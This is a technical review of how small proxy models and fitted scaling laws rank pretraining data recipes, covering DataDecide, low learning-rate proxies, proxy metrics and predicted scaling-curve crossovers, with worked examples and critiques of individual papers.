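Ranking recipes at one size assumes that their order will be the same at the target size. If 30 of the 300 pairs really reversed between 150M and 1B, a 150M proxy could get at most 90% right, however many seeds the team averaged. A team could avoid this limit by training models of several sizes on each recipe and extending a curve to the target size, since the curves could then predict that a recipe that starts behind but improves faster will overtake.

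Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this. Their standard method has two steps. The first predicts a model's loss L on a benchmark's answers from its training compute C, and the second converts that loss into accuracy:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

All letters except C and L are constants fitted separately for each recipe. None of the eight versions beat ranking the recipes at a single model size with the same compute.

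The prediction errors may explain this. Even when fitted to every model size below 1B, the standard method missed the accuracy of the 1B models by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and the best version missed by 2.6. Those errors are large compared with the 7.6-point gap between the best and worst recipes' average scores. An error shared by every recipe wouldn't change the ranking, but each recipe has its own fitted curve, so much of the error probably differs between recipes. One version with five constants, which treats parameters and tokens separately, missed by 65 points. This is not surprising, because every model in the suite has about the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the data can't separate their effects.

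Magnusson and colleagues argue that ranking recipes at one size could not work so well if many pairs changed order between sizes, but they also report that the curves they observed cross frequently. Both can be true if many of the crossings are between recipes so similar that noise alone can swap them. They say they could not easily separate noise from true crossovers.

There is wider evidence that benchmark scores are hard to extrapolate. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had predicted task scores from loss. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

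They also found that changing the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between datasets. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on RedPajama (an open mixture of web pages and other sources) seemed to do better at a given loss than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed better.

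Lourie, Hu and Cho then evaluated 200 DataDecide checkpoints on the same loss measure as the earlier project's models and compared results on the ten tasks the two projects share. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scaled irregularly in the earlier project but cleanly in DataDecide. BoolQ showed a trend in the earlier project, whose models covered a wider range of losses, but none in DataDecide. A team therefore can't assume that a scaling curve that worked for another project's models will work for its own.

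This is a more serious problem for fitted curves than for rankings. If all the recipes follow roughly the same irregular curve, their ranking can still be correct. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues raise doubts about comparing datasets with small runs. Those doubts seem too pessimistic for a team that only needs to rank its recipes, since DataDecide's proxies ordered most pairs correctly without predicting exact scores.

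Developers can use both methods together. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses rankings at one model size for quick comparisons, then fits scaling laws to check that the order holds at other sizes.

Better extrapolation may still be possible. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the end of a training run from its beginning. Given the starts of two runs, the network correctly predicted which would finish ahead 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for a conventional fitted curve. The runs in each pair differed in their training settings, so the result doesn't show that the method can also predict which of two datasets will win.

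### Getting more out of very small models

Other researchers have used the suite to find better measures for the smallest proxies. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) introduced rBridge in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*. A much stronger model first writes out its reasoning for each test question. The proxy's score depends on the probability it assigns to each token of that reasoning. Tokens to which the stronger model assigned high probability count for more, which is meant to reduce the influence of formatting and arbitrary wording.

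The idea is that a small model best predicts text that resembles its training data, and written reasoning looks more like ordinary writing than a bare answer does. Across five reasoning benchmarks, a 1B model's loss was about 75% lower on the written reasoning than on the benchmarks' own answers.

rBridge correctly predicted the better dataset in 80.8% of DataDecide's pairs, using proxies with fewer than 100 million parameters. It needed 100 to 733 times less compute than the other measures for the same decision accuracy. But Koh and colleagues tested it on only two of the ten benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, so the 80.8% is not directly comparable with the 80% for all ten.

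*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses all ten. Its method also runs proxies on a stronger model's solutions, but it does not need that model's probabilities, so a human expert could write the solutions instead. The best measure is the share of positions where the solution's next token is among the five tokens to which the proxy assigns the highest probability, with common tokens weighted more heavily. With 4M models, which use about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, this measure picked the better dataset in more than 85% of pairs. Ranking by benchmark accuracy takes over 10% of the target's compute to do as well.

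That would be a remarkable saving, but the researchers picked this measure as the best of 80 after seeing how well each one matched the 1B ranking, so some of its lead is probably luck. Another experiment in the same paper, in which they ranked 18 finished models on six reasoning benchmarks, gives a rough idea of how much. The best single measure had an average rank correlation of 0.62 when they chose it using all the results, and 0.54 when they chose it on some benchmarks and tested it on others. To be sure how well the winning measure would rank a new set of recipes, someone would have to train 1B models on them.

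Reusing the same recipes makes this problem worse. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, also scores its forecasts by decision accuracy on these 25 recipes. The more methods researchers tune and compare on the same 300 pairs, the more likely some will do well by chance.

### How far the results reach

The largest models in DataDecide have about 1 billion parameters, so the suite can't show whether a 150M model would still pick the better dataset 80% of the time for a 70B model. The step from 150M to 1B is a factor of 52 in compute, smaller than the 175-fold step that Khaddaj and colleagues tested. Predictions from the 4M models cover a much wider gap, but the target is still only a 1B model.

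DataComp-LM provides some evidence for larger targets. Li, Fang and colleagues reported in 2024 that, across about ten datasets, scores at 7 billion parameters had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with scores from 400M models and above 0.9 with scores from 1B models. This is encouraging, and a 7B target is much closer to what developers use, but the result is again a correlation over very few datasets. Magnusson and colleagues also point out that the DataComp-LM team did not release the models behind its decisions or compare several recipes at its largest scale, so outsiders can't check whether it picked the best recipe.

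All the benchmarks behind the main result are multiple-choice tests that suit small models. A team that cares about long programs or difficult mathematics would need other tests, and probably a larger target model. The suite also covers only one training ratio, 100 tokens per parameter, although that is closer to current practice than 20 tokens per parameter.

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size with formulas that depend on model size, so all 25 recipes shared the same settings at each size. The results therefore don't cover the case Wang and colleagues study, in which developers tune the target model's hyperparameters separately for each recipe.

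## How the learning rate changes the ranking of datasets

DataDecide uses the same training settings for every dataset, so only the data differs between runs. Wang and colleagues argue that this leads to the wrong comparison, because developers tune a large run to suit its data. OpenAI, for example, set GPT-3's batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each parameter update) using a statistic that depends on the data. A dataset that does badly under the shared settings could still do best under settings tuned to it.

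They therefore define the best recipe as the one with the lowest target loss after tuning:

best recipe = argminᵢ min_λ L(Dᵢ, λ).

L(Dᵢ, λ) is the target model's loss on held-out text after training on recipe i with settings λ. For each recipe, the team tries many settings and keeps the best result (the inner minimum). It then compares only those best results (the outer minimum).

### Reversals at ordinary learning rates

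Wang and colleagues trained GPT2-Small, a model with 125 million parameters, on two versions of DCLM-Baseline. The versions differ in how strictly a filter removes pages that repeat themselves. The original drops a page if more than 15% of its characters belong to repeated five-word sequences, or more than 10% to repeated ten-word sequences. The stricter version lowers these limits to 8% and 3%. (They call this deduplication, though the filter looks for repetition within a page, not for copies of the page elsewhere.)

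One experiment compared the original version of a dataset with a more strictly filtered version, using three random seeds and two similar learning rates, both close to the best for the model. At the lower rate, the original version gave a lower loss on the Pile and a higher average score on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures. Two careful teams running the same comparison could therefore recommend opposite filters because they chose slightly different learning rates.

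Wang and colleagues found a second example with Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They made six mixtures of web pages from RedPajama-V2, which sorts pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia according to a simple statistical model. The mixtures took between 50% and 100% of their text from the better-scoring pages, and the researchers trained the model on each one at a range of learning rates. Mixtures with more high-scoring pages needed higher rates. The 70% mixture looked best at 3 × 10⁻³, but its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50% mixture's when each was trained at its own best rate. This case is less worrying than the first because the six mixtures ranked correctly at every rate below 10⁻³, including the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴.

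The learning rate also affects decisions about when to use the best data. Many developers train on web pages first and finish on a smaller collection rich in mathematics and code. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) trained models of 630 million and 3 billion parameters in more than 250 runs, keeping the amount of mathematical text fixed and varying when it appeared in the last stage of training.

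When the learning rate fell steadily throughout that stage, the models reached a lower loss on mathematics if the mathematical text came earlier, mixed with web pages. When the rate stayed constant, they did best with all the mathematical text at the very end. A likely reason is that text hardly changes the model once the rate is low. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* describes the same problem for developers who sort all their data from worst to best.

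In all 19 sweeps in the first of these projects, keeping the learning rate high after the mathematics appeared and lowering it only near the end worked best. This is good independent evidence that developers can't judge data separately from the learning rate. However, the project did not test Wang and colleagues' proposed remedy of training the proxies at a much lower rate.

### What happens in a single training step

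Wang and colleagues explain the reversals with a calculation for one step of training. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. A training step moves the parameters θ against the gradient ∇ℓ of the loss on the training text, by a distance proportional to the learning rate η. To see what this does to the loss on held-out text, ℓ_val, they expand it to second order:

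ℓ_val(θ − η∇ℓ) − ℓ_val(θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val·∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ.

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the held-out loss. If a stands for ∇ℓ_val·∇ℓ and b for ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ, this becomes

change in loss ≈ −ηa + η²b/2.

The first quantity, a, is the gradient alignment, which is large when a step that improves the model on the training text also improves it on the held-out text. The second, b, is the curvature along the step, which determines how quickly the benefit diminishes as the step gets longer. Halving the learning rate η halves the alignment term but quarters the curvature term, so at very low rates almost only the alignment matters.

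Suppose recipe A has a = 1.0 and b = 20, and recipe B has a = 0.9 and b = 10.

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0090 | −0.0085 | A |
| 0.02 | −0.0160 | −0.0160 | tie |
| 0.04 | −0.0240 | −0.0280 | B |

Dataset A ranks higher at a learning rate of 0.01 because it has better alignment, but lower at 0.04 because it has greater curvature. The two datasets tie when the learning rate equals twice the difference in alignment divided by the difference in curvature, which is 2 × 0.1/10 = 0.02.

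Recipe B is better when each recipe is trained at its own best learning rate. The formula reaches its lowest value at η = a/b, where the change in loss is −a²/(2b). The change is −0.025 for A, at a rate of 0.05, and −0.0405 for B, at a rate of 0.09. But a team that used a very low rate for both would choose A.

In a single step, recipes rank by a when the learning rate is very low and by a²/b when it is tuned. This calculation shows how a ranking can flip, but not that the low-rate ranking is the right one. Real training takes thousands of steps, during which the alignment and curvature keep changing, so only complete training runs can settle the question.

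The tie formula has another awkward consequence. If B's alignment were 0.99 instead of 0.9, with the same curvature, the reversal would come at a rate of 0.002 instead of 0.02. The more alike two recipes are in alignment, the lower the rate may have to be. Wang and colleagues derive a general upper limit on the rate, which also allows for the noise from estimating gradients on small batches:

η ≤ Δa / (λ_max (G² + σ²/B)).

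Δa is the smallest difference in alignment between any two candidate recipes, λ_max the largest curvature in any direction, G the largest gradient, σ² the largest gradient noise and B the batch size. The researchers estimated the limit by training on each recipe for 500 steps, and it fell within the range of learning rates that worked well in their experiments. A team comparing much more similar recipes might need a lower rate.

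### Testing very low learning rates

The proposed change is to train the proxies at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, compared with an ordinary 3 × 10⁻⁴ for GPT2-Small, and keep everything else the same. A model trained this way learns too slowly to be useful as a product, but the data team only needs it to rank recipes. The rate can't be arbitrarily low, because when a 32-bit number is close to 1, the computer rounds away changes much smaller than 10⁻⁷.

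Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 recipes. Ten vary the sources within the Pile, six are the RedPajama-V2 mixtures, and four change the repetition filter on DCLM-Baseline. The other three are C4, RefinedWeb (another filtered web dataset) and DCLM-Baseline. The proxy models were GPT2-Small, OPT-125M and Pythia-70M, and the main targets were GPT2-Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-1B.

For each recipe, they tuned the target over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. That makes 72 combinations per recipe, or 1,656 for one target on all 23 recipes. The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs, most of them presumably small. The computation required helps explain why other researchers have rarely tuned their targets.

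At ordinary learning rates, the Spearman correlation between the proxies' ranking and GPT2-Large's tuned ranking was below 0.75. At low rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three proxies. Low rates also reduced the regret, which is the extra loss from training the target on only the proxy's few best recipes rather than on the best one available. With an ordinary proxy, the regret could exceed 0.25, which is more than the gap of just over 0.2 between the best and worst RedPajama mixtures after tuning.

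The difference between Spearman correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 is smaller than it sounds. If both sets of losses follow bell curves, the proxy orders about 78% of pairs correctly at 0.75 and about 88% at 0.92. The 78% is close to the 80% that DataDecide's 150M proxies achieved on different recipes, with benchmark accuracy as the target. *Olmix* (2026) reports a rank correlation above 0.75 in another setting, about 0.90 between 30M proxies and 1B targets across data mixtures.

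The most prominent result, a plot of all 23 recipes for GPT2-Small and Pythia-1B, shows a correlation above 0.95 with a very low learning rate. The plot's caption gives that rate as 10⁻⁶ but the main text gives 10⁻⁵, and nothing else in the paper shows which is correct. Both values are within the recommended range, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine the general finding, but it matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the plot.

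Other settings mattered much less than the learning rate. With low learning rates, the correlation stayed above 0.90 when Wang and colleagues varied the proxy's batch size from 32 to 256 and its weight decay from 0.001 to 1. They also trained proxies on up to 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the compute-optimal ratio, and the correlation stayed above 0.85, though they could run that test with only 14 recipes and a 410M target.

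Low learning rates may also save compute. With Pythia-70M, the ranking after 3,000 of about 11,000 steps already had a correlation above 0.95 with the tuned target's ranking. An earlier version of the work, *How to Recommend a Dataset for Model Training Team?*, reports that a few hundred steps are enough. In the later experiments, however, rankings were noticeably worse at 1,000 steps, when the learning rate was still rising to its planned value. Shortening that initial rise from 2,000 steps to 200 largely fixed this, but Wang and colleagues describe the result as preliminary.

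Rankings at low learning rates also varied less between random seeds, so a team could use fewer repeated runs. All this evidence seems to come from one group of researchers, whose largest target model had a billion parameters. Every run used each piece of text only once, so the results don't cover repeated data. Ideally, an independent group would test the method with new recipes and a larger target model.

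### The theorem and its conditions

Wang and colleagues also prove that low learning rates give the right ranking for a much simpler kind of model. A random-feature model is a neural network with two layers, in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and training changes only the second. For an input x, it computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ θⱼ σ(uⱼ·x).

The width m is the number of terms in the sum, the uⱼ are fixed random weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights θⱼ to reduce the model's squared error.

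Consider two datasets, and suppose that an infinitely wide model would reach a different held-out loss on each after full training. The theorem guarantees that a finite model will put the two datasets in the same order, on average over its randomness, if three things hold. The model must be wide enough, it must train for enough steps T, and its learning rate must satisfy

c₀/T ≤ η ≤ min(αBm, η_max),

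where B is the batch size and c₀, α and η_max are constants that depend on the datasets.

The datasets have to meet some conditions too. Each input must have exactly one correct output, a condition known as having no label noise. Both datasets must cover every possible input, and an infinitely wide model must be able to represent the correct outputs exactly. They must also be compatible with the held-out data, which means that for a wide model trained for a long time, the settings that minimise the held-out loss also make the model fit its training data perfectly. (There is a further technical condition on the random features.)

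The proof splits the finite model's error into three parts. The first comes from limited width and shrinks as the model gets wider. The second comes from noise in the updates and shrinks as the learning rate η falls. The third comes from unfinished training and is proportional to (1 − ηλ)ᵀ, where T is the number of steps and λ is a positive constant. This third part is large if the learning rate is too low for the number of steps, so the theorem sets a lower limit of c₀/T on the learning rate.

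That lower limit makes the theorem hard to apply to real proxies, because it requires the model to train almost to completion. Wang and colleagues say that their recommended rates converge too slowly for complete training. Over Pythia-70M's roughly 11,000 training steps, lowering the rate from the usual 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ reduces the product ηT from 11 to 0.011. Nobody knows what c₀ would be for a transformer, or whether it would have a meaningful value, so one can't prove that 0.011 is too small. But the experiments use models that have barely started learning, not the nearly trained ones the theorem describes.

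Some of the conditions on the data also fail for language. Many different words can follow the same passage, so language data has plenty of label noise. Under the requirements of one correct output and full coverage, an infinitely wide model learns the same function from two datasets that contain the same inputs and correct outputs in different proportions. Their final losses are equal, so the theorem doesn't apply. Filtering and mixing change the proportions of different texts, so the theorem doesn't cover a good part of what data teams do.

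Transformers also differ from random-feature models because all their layers learn, and a larger transformer may learn features that a smaller one can't. The theorem only guarantees success for learning rates below some unknown limit, so it doesn't show that ordinary rates give worse rankings. The theorem makes the remedy more plausible, but the case for using it with language models depends on the experiments.

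### Do low rates mainly reward similarity to the test text?

The gradient alignment a measures how similar the training text is to the held-out text, based on the model's gradients. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity mostly determines the rankings at low learning rates. Their main held-out text came from the Pile, as did ten of the 23 recipes, so the method may simply be identifying text that resembles the Pile.

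All ten Pile recipes probably have a lower tuned loss on the Pile than the other 13. If so, a ranking that put those ten first and ordered the recipes within each group at random would have an expected Spearman correlation of 0.74, about the same as proxies at ordinary rates. On the same assumption, a ranking would need an average correlation of roughly 0.7 within the two groups to reach 0.92, so the low-rate proxies' ranking must reflect more than where the text came from. Correlations computed on the other 13 recipes alone would show how much more.

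Wang and colleagues measured the alignment directly by summing it over the first 2,000 training steps. At low learning rates, the totals for GPT2-Small and GPT2-Large had a correlation above 0.98 across the 23 recipes, so the recipes' relative resemblance to the Pile was largely the same for both models. GPT2-Small's totals also correlated at about 0.88 with the tuned target's ranking, even at higher rates, where the correlation based on its loss fell below 0.4.

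This supports the paper's explanation of why low learning rates work. It also means similarity alone predicts most of the tuned ranking, so a low-rate proxy may not add much to a direct measurement of similarity. That measurement is imperfect because it assumes the simplest form of training, while the models used AdamW, which rescales the update for each parameter.

Rewarding similarity to the held-out text isn't necessarily a fault, because the tuned target's loss on the Pile also depends on how much its training text resembles the Pile. It is appropriate if the held-out text represents what the developer wants the model to do well, but it makes the choice of that text very important. In the RedPajama comparison, the mixture with the most low-scoring pages ranked first. RedPajama's scores are higher for pages that resemble Wikipedia, which is only a small part of the Pile. Held-out text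 from an encyclopedia might have produced the opposite ranking.

Low learning rates also improved the proxies' predictions on the five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and ARC Easy, and reduced the accuracy a team would lose by relying on the proxies. This makes it less likely that the whole improvement is an artefact of the Pile recipes. But all five are multiple-choice tests of fairly basic knowledge and reasoning, and models with a billion parameters or fewer can't show much about harder skills.

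### Larger models are easier to tune

Wang and colleagues expect that if changing the learning rate reorders the datasets on a small model, tuning a larger model will almost certainly change the order further. The experiments by Lourie and colleagues in *Small-Scale Experiments* suggest otherwise. They show that small models are easier to tune badly and that fewer settings matter much as models grow. The estimated effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of independent ways in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss, drops to about one in the larger models.

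If large models lose little from imperfect settings, then training a large target model with the same settings on every data recipe should produce much the same ranking as tuning the settings for each recipe. Most ranking errors would then come from the proxy. This is only an inference from the results of Lourie and colleagues, because they kept their data fixed and their largest model had 268 million parameters.

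Another project compared the best settings on different data. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models and fitted a formula for the best learning rate:

η = 1.79 N^(−0.713) D^(0.307).

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and D is the number of training tokens. A similar formula gives the batch size. Neither formula depends on what the text contains. Li and colleagues then tested the formulas on three new mixtures: one with Chinese text added, one with 32% code and one with 57% code. On each, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.25% of the best found by an extensive search.

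At a loss of 2.5, 0.25% is only about 0.006. By this evidence, a team that uses good general settings gains very little from tuning them for each recipe, and shared settings could lead it to misrank only recipes that are nearly tied. That is hard to reconcile with the difference of more than 0.05 between the RedPajama mixtures. This may be partly because 3 × 10⁻³, the learning rate where that reversal appeared, was a poor choice for several of the mixtures. The kind of data may also matter, since the mixtures in *Predictable Scale* differ in language and in the amount of code, whereas Wang and colleagues found their reversals when they changed how strictly they filtered web pages. Nobody seems to have tested the formula on recipes that differ in filtering strictness.

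A team could also avoid the problem by tuning the proxy separately for each recipe. Wang and colleagues reject this as too compute-intensive and too noisy, but the compute required depends heavily on the size of the proxy. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 random combinations of settings at each model size to get an accurate scaling curve. With 64, the curve was visible but predicted larger models poorly, and with 4 or 16 there was no recognisable curve.

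They calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Trying 256 combinations on each of 23 recipes takes 5,888 runs. At 34 million parameters, these use as much compute as about six 1B runs, and at 4 million, 9% of one. By the same arithmetic, training GPT2-Small once on each recipe at a low rate takes about a third of the compute of a 1B run. Directly comparing thoroughly tuned 4M proxies with 125M models trained at a low rate would therefore be feasible, apart from the compute needed to tune the targets.

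Even with better tuning, it would be risky to predict results far beyond the sizes a team has trained. Lourie and colleagues repeatedly fitted scaling curves to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near those sizes but diverged at larger ones. Predictions at very large sizes depend mostly on the curve's estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach, and this estimate varied widely from sample to sample.

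The same uncertainty affected their comparison of two model designs, which differ in where the network rescales its internal values. When they let each design have its own lowest possible loss, the fitted curves showed the trailing design overtaking the leading one at sizes larger than any they had trained. The leading design stayed ahead when they assumed that both shared the same lowest loss. Both fits used the same data, so the predicted crossover came entirely from letting the lowest losses differ.

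## Fitted scaling curves that cross

Curves fitted through several model sizes can predict that one recipe will overtake another. But the prediction may come entirely from the researchers' assumptions about the lowest possible losses, as with Lourie and colleagues' two model designs. To judge a predicted crossover, we need to know which part of the curve produces it.

### The parts of the curve

The usual formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla:

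L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term is the loss added by a finite model, and the third is the loss added by finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

One of Hoffmann and colleagues' fits has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With these constants, a proxy with 57 million parameters and 1.1 billion tokens has a loss of 1.69 + 0.94 + 1.21 = 3.84. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, has a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The last two terms make up more than half of the proxy's loss but add only about 0.25 to Chinchilla's. A recipe with smaller A and B but a higher E than another could therefore have a lower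 loss at the proxy size and a higher loss at the target size.

A recipe can affect the floor because the test text usually differs from the training text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, approximate the floor as the entropy of the test text (how unpredictable it is even to a perfect model) plus a penalty for the mismatch between the training and test text. Neither part can be negative, and the entropy of ordinary language is well above zero.

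Researchers disagree about whether a recipe can change the exponents. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives an exponent that falls as the data becomes more redundant, so removing duplicates could make the curve steeper. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general properties of transformers fix both exponents at about 1/3, and that data mainly changes the coefficients A and B. Their formula fits the Chinchilla losses well, though they call this a hypothesis that needs more testing.

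If Liu and Gore are right, crossovers should be rarer. Suppose every model trains on r tokens per parameter, so that D = rN. With both exponents at 1/3, the formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/r^(1/3)) / N^(1/3).

If two recipes have the same floor, the one with the smaller bracket has the lower loss at every model size. The order can reverse if the floors differ, or if the target has a different r from the proxies. Raising r shrinks the data term, which favours a recipe with a small A and a large B. A team that tests its proxies at 20 tokens per parameter and then trains the target at a ratio many times higher could therefore see the order reverse.

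### When better data stays better

Some researchers assume that data quality only changes the effective number of tokens, so that a billion tokens of poor text count as, say, 700 million good ones. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, calculated these "effective training tokens" from how varied a text is and another model's estimate of how synthetic it is. They fitted a formula using over 200 models of 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and its estimates correlated at 0.83 with the models' accuracy on eight reasoning tasks.

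If a recipe's quality q only multiplies the effective amount of data, the data term becomes B/(qD)^β. A higher q then lowers the loss at every N and D, so the curves may get closer but never cross, and only noise can make a proxy rank the recipes in the wrong order.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, proposed a law of this kind:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E.

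Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse. To test the law, they replaced half the tokens with random ones in a chosen share of passages from C4, and defined Q as the share of passages left intact. They trained one small model design on 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens at seven quality levels, three times each, for 63 runs. The fit gave β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401.

Under the fitted law, damaging half the passages raises the loss by about 0.13 at 1 billion tokens and 0.05 at 10 billion. Clean text still gives a lower loss at 10 billion tokens, but a team relying on the smaller runs would overestimate the benefit of cleaning.

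The paper misinterprets γ. Its derivation gives the effective number of tokens as D·Q^γ, but the formula implies D·Q^(γ/β), because D^β Q^γ = (D·Q^(γ/β))^β. The paper concludes from γ ≈ 0.4 that models tolerate damaged text better than theory predicts. But β is also about 0.4, so γ/β is about 1. A dataset with a quarter of its passages damaged is therefore equivalent to a clean dataset with about 75% as many tokens, as if the model learned nothing from the damaged passages. In a parallel experiment on translation, γ/β was about 0.7, so the models did show some tolerance there.

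The experiment supports the simple law for random damage, but clean text should beat a damaged copy of itself at any model size. Choosing between filtered web text and textbooks changes what the text is about, so the floor can change too. Subramanyam and colleagues used only one model size for each task, so their runs can't show whether quality also affects the parameter term.

### A worked crossover

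If a team always splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the joint formula reduces to a floor plus a single power of compute, with the exponent αβ/(α + β). This exponent is about 0.15 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants.

Let x be the compute in multiples of the proxy budget, and take two invented recipes with an exponent of 0.1:

A: loss = 2.0 + 1.0x^(−0.1)

B: loss = 1.8 + 1.25x^(−0.1).

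| Compute (x) | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.58 | 3.78 | A |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.05 | A |
| 9.3 | 2.80 | 2.80 | tie |
| 100 | 2.63 | 2.59 | B |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 2.43 | B |

A proxy at x = 1 correctly ranks A first at that size, and more random seeds would only confirm that ranking. A and B have the same exponent, so the reversal comes entirely from B's lower floor and larger coefficient. Fixed exponents, as in Liu and Gore's theory, would therefore not prevent such a reversal.

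Near the tie, choosing wrongly makes almost no difference. Further out, the gap is small in loss but large in compute. A needs about twice the compute to match B's loss at x = 100, and about five times as much at x = 1,000.

Small runs give the team a useful hint that the curves will cross, because the gap between the recipes shrinks from 0.20 at x = 0.01 to 0.05 at x = 1. If the team knew that the exponent was 0.1, it could calculate where the recipes tie from those two gaps. An error of only 0.01 in the second gap would move the predicted tie from x = 9.3 to about 5 or 20, but the team would still correctly choose B for a target at x = 1,000.

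In practice, the team also has to estimate the exponents and floors, and a curve with a low floor and a slow decline can fit small runs almost as well as one with a high floor and a faster decline. For example, the curve 1.5 + 1.49x^(−0.072) stays within about 0.01 of A's true curve from x = 0.01 to x = 1, so ordinary noise could easily hide the difference. At x = 1,000, however, it predicts a loss of 2.41 for A instead of 2.50, so the team would wrongly choose A over B, whose true loss is 2.43.

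### What QualityPajama found

Ardalani and colleagues ran the largest test of how recipes change these curves. They built QualityPajama, a collection of 23 datasets made from the web pages in RedPajama-V2. Fourteen come from filters that remove offensive, badly formatted or duplicate pages, or that select pages by sentence length or PageRank (a score based on links from other pages). The other nine contain pages that a language model rewrote as encyclopedia-style articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters, alone or mixed with the original pages.

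They trained over 2,000 models with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters and fitted the joint formula to each dataset. One section of the paper uses A and α for tokens and B and β for parameters, but the appendix and figures do the opposite. The table follows the figures, which match the formula above. The first three rows add filters cumulatively, and the last two each make a different addition to the third.

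| Recipe | A | α | B | β | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting web pages | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Badly formatted pages removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Only pages with high PageRank | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

(Another table in the paper gives somewhat different exponents, such as 0.35 and 0.21 for the last row.)

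Data selection often improves some of the fitted constants and worsens others. Removing exact duplicates lowers both coefficients, which reduces loss, but it also lowers α, which increases loss. Ardalani and colleagues report that the fitted curves frequently cross and conclude that small experiments are often misleading.

They also find that the best recipe depends on whether tokens or parameters are limited. With unlimited tokens and a billion parameters, removing offensive pages and applying no further filters looks best in the table. With unlimited parameters and 10 billion tokens, removing exact duplicates looks best. The general point makes sense, since a filter that helps a model learn from few tokens needn't help one that has plenty. But both comparisons assume unlimited tokens or parameters, so each is an extrapolation even at model sizes that the researchers trained.

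Some of the variation in the fitted constants probably comes from the fitting. Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation is 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. A steeper curve needs a larger coefficient to pass through the same points. For example, if α rises from 0.34 to 0.44, A must be about 8 times larger to keep the parameter term the same at a billion parameters. Fits to noisy copies of a single dataset would therefore show the same pattern. Ardalani and colleagues instead treat the correlations as a real tension between the parts of the law.

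### Observed and projected crossings

The largest runs on filtered data used 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations. The fitted curves extend to 10²⁷ operations in one figure and 10³⁵ in another. Llama 3.1 405B, which the plots mark as today's scale, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

In the plot comparing the table's five recipes by compute, removing exact duplicates gives the lowest loss at every budget that the filtering runs reached. Any change in which recipe is best occurs at larger budgets. Another plot compares removing exact duplicates with a looser rule that also removes near-duplicates. According to the printed constants, the looser rule gives lower loss until around 10³² operations, tens of billions of times more than the largest filtering run. Exact deduplication gives lower loss beyond that point only because its fitted loss floor is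 0.05, while the looser rule's is 0.13.

Neither floor is believable. A floor of 0.05 would mean that an ideal model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 95%, and a floor of 0.16 would mean 85%. People can continue most sentences in many reasonable ways, so no model could predict ordinary text that confidently. Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69 implies a probability of about 18%.

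For 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, the constants in the table also give losses that look oddly high, between about 4.3 and 8.6, compared with 2.3 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. Different tokenizers and test texts are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The printed constants may be averages over several test texts. Averaging A and α separately would not produce the average curve, so a crossing calculated from those averages might not exist on any of the texts.

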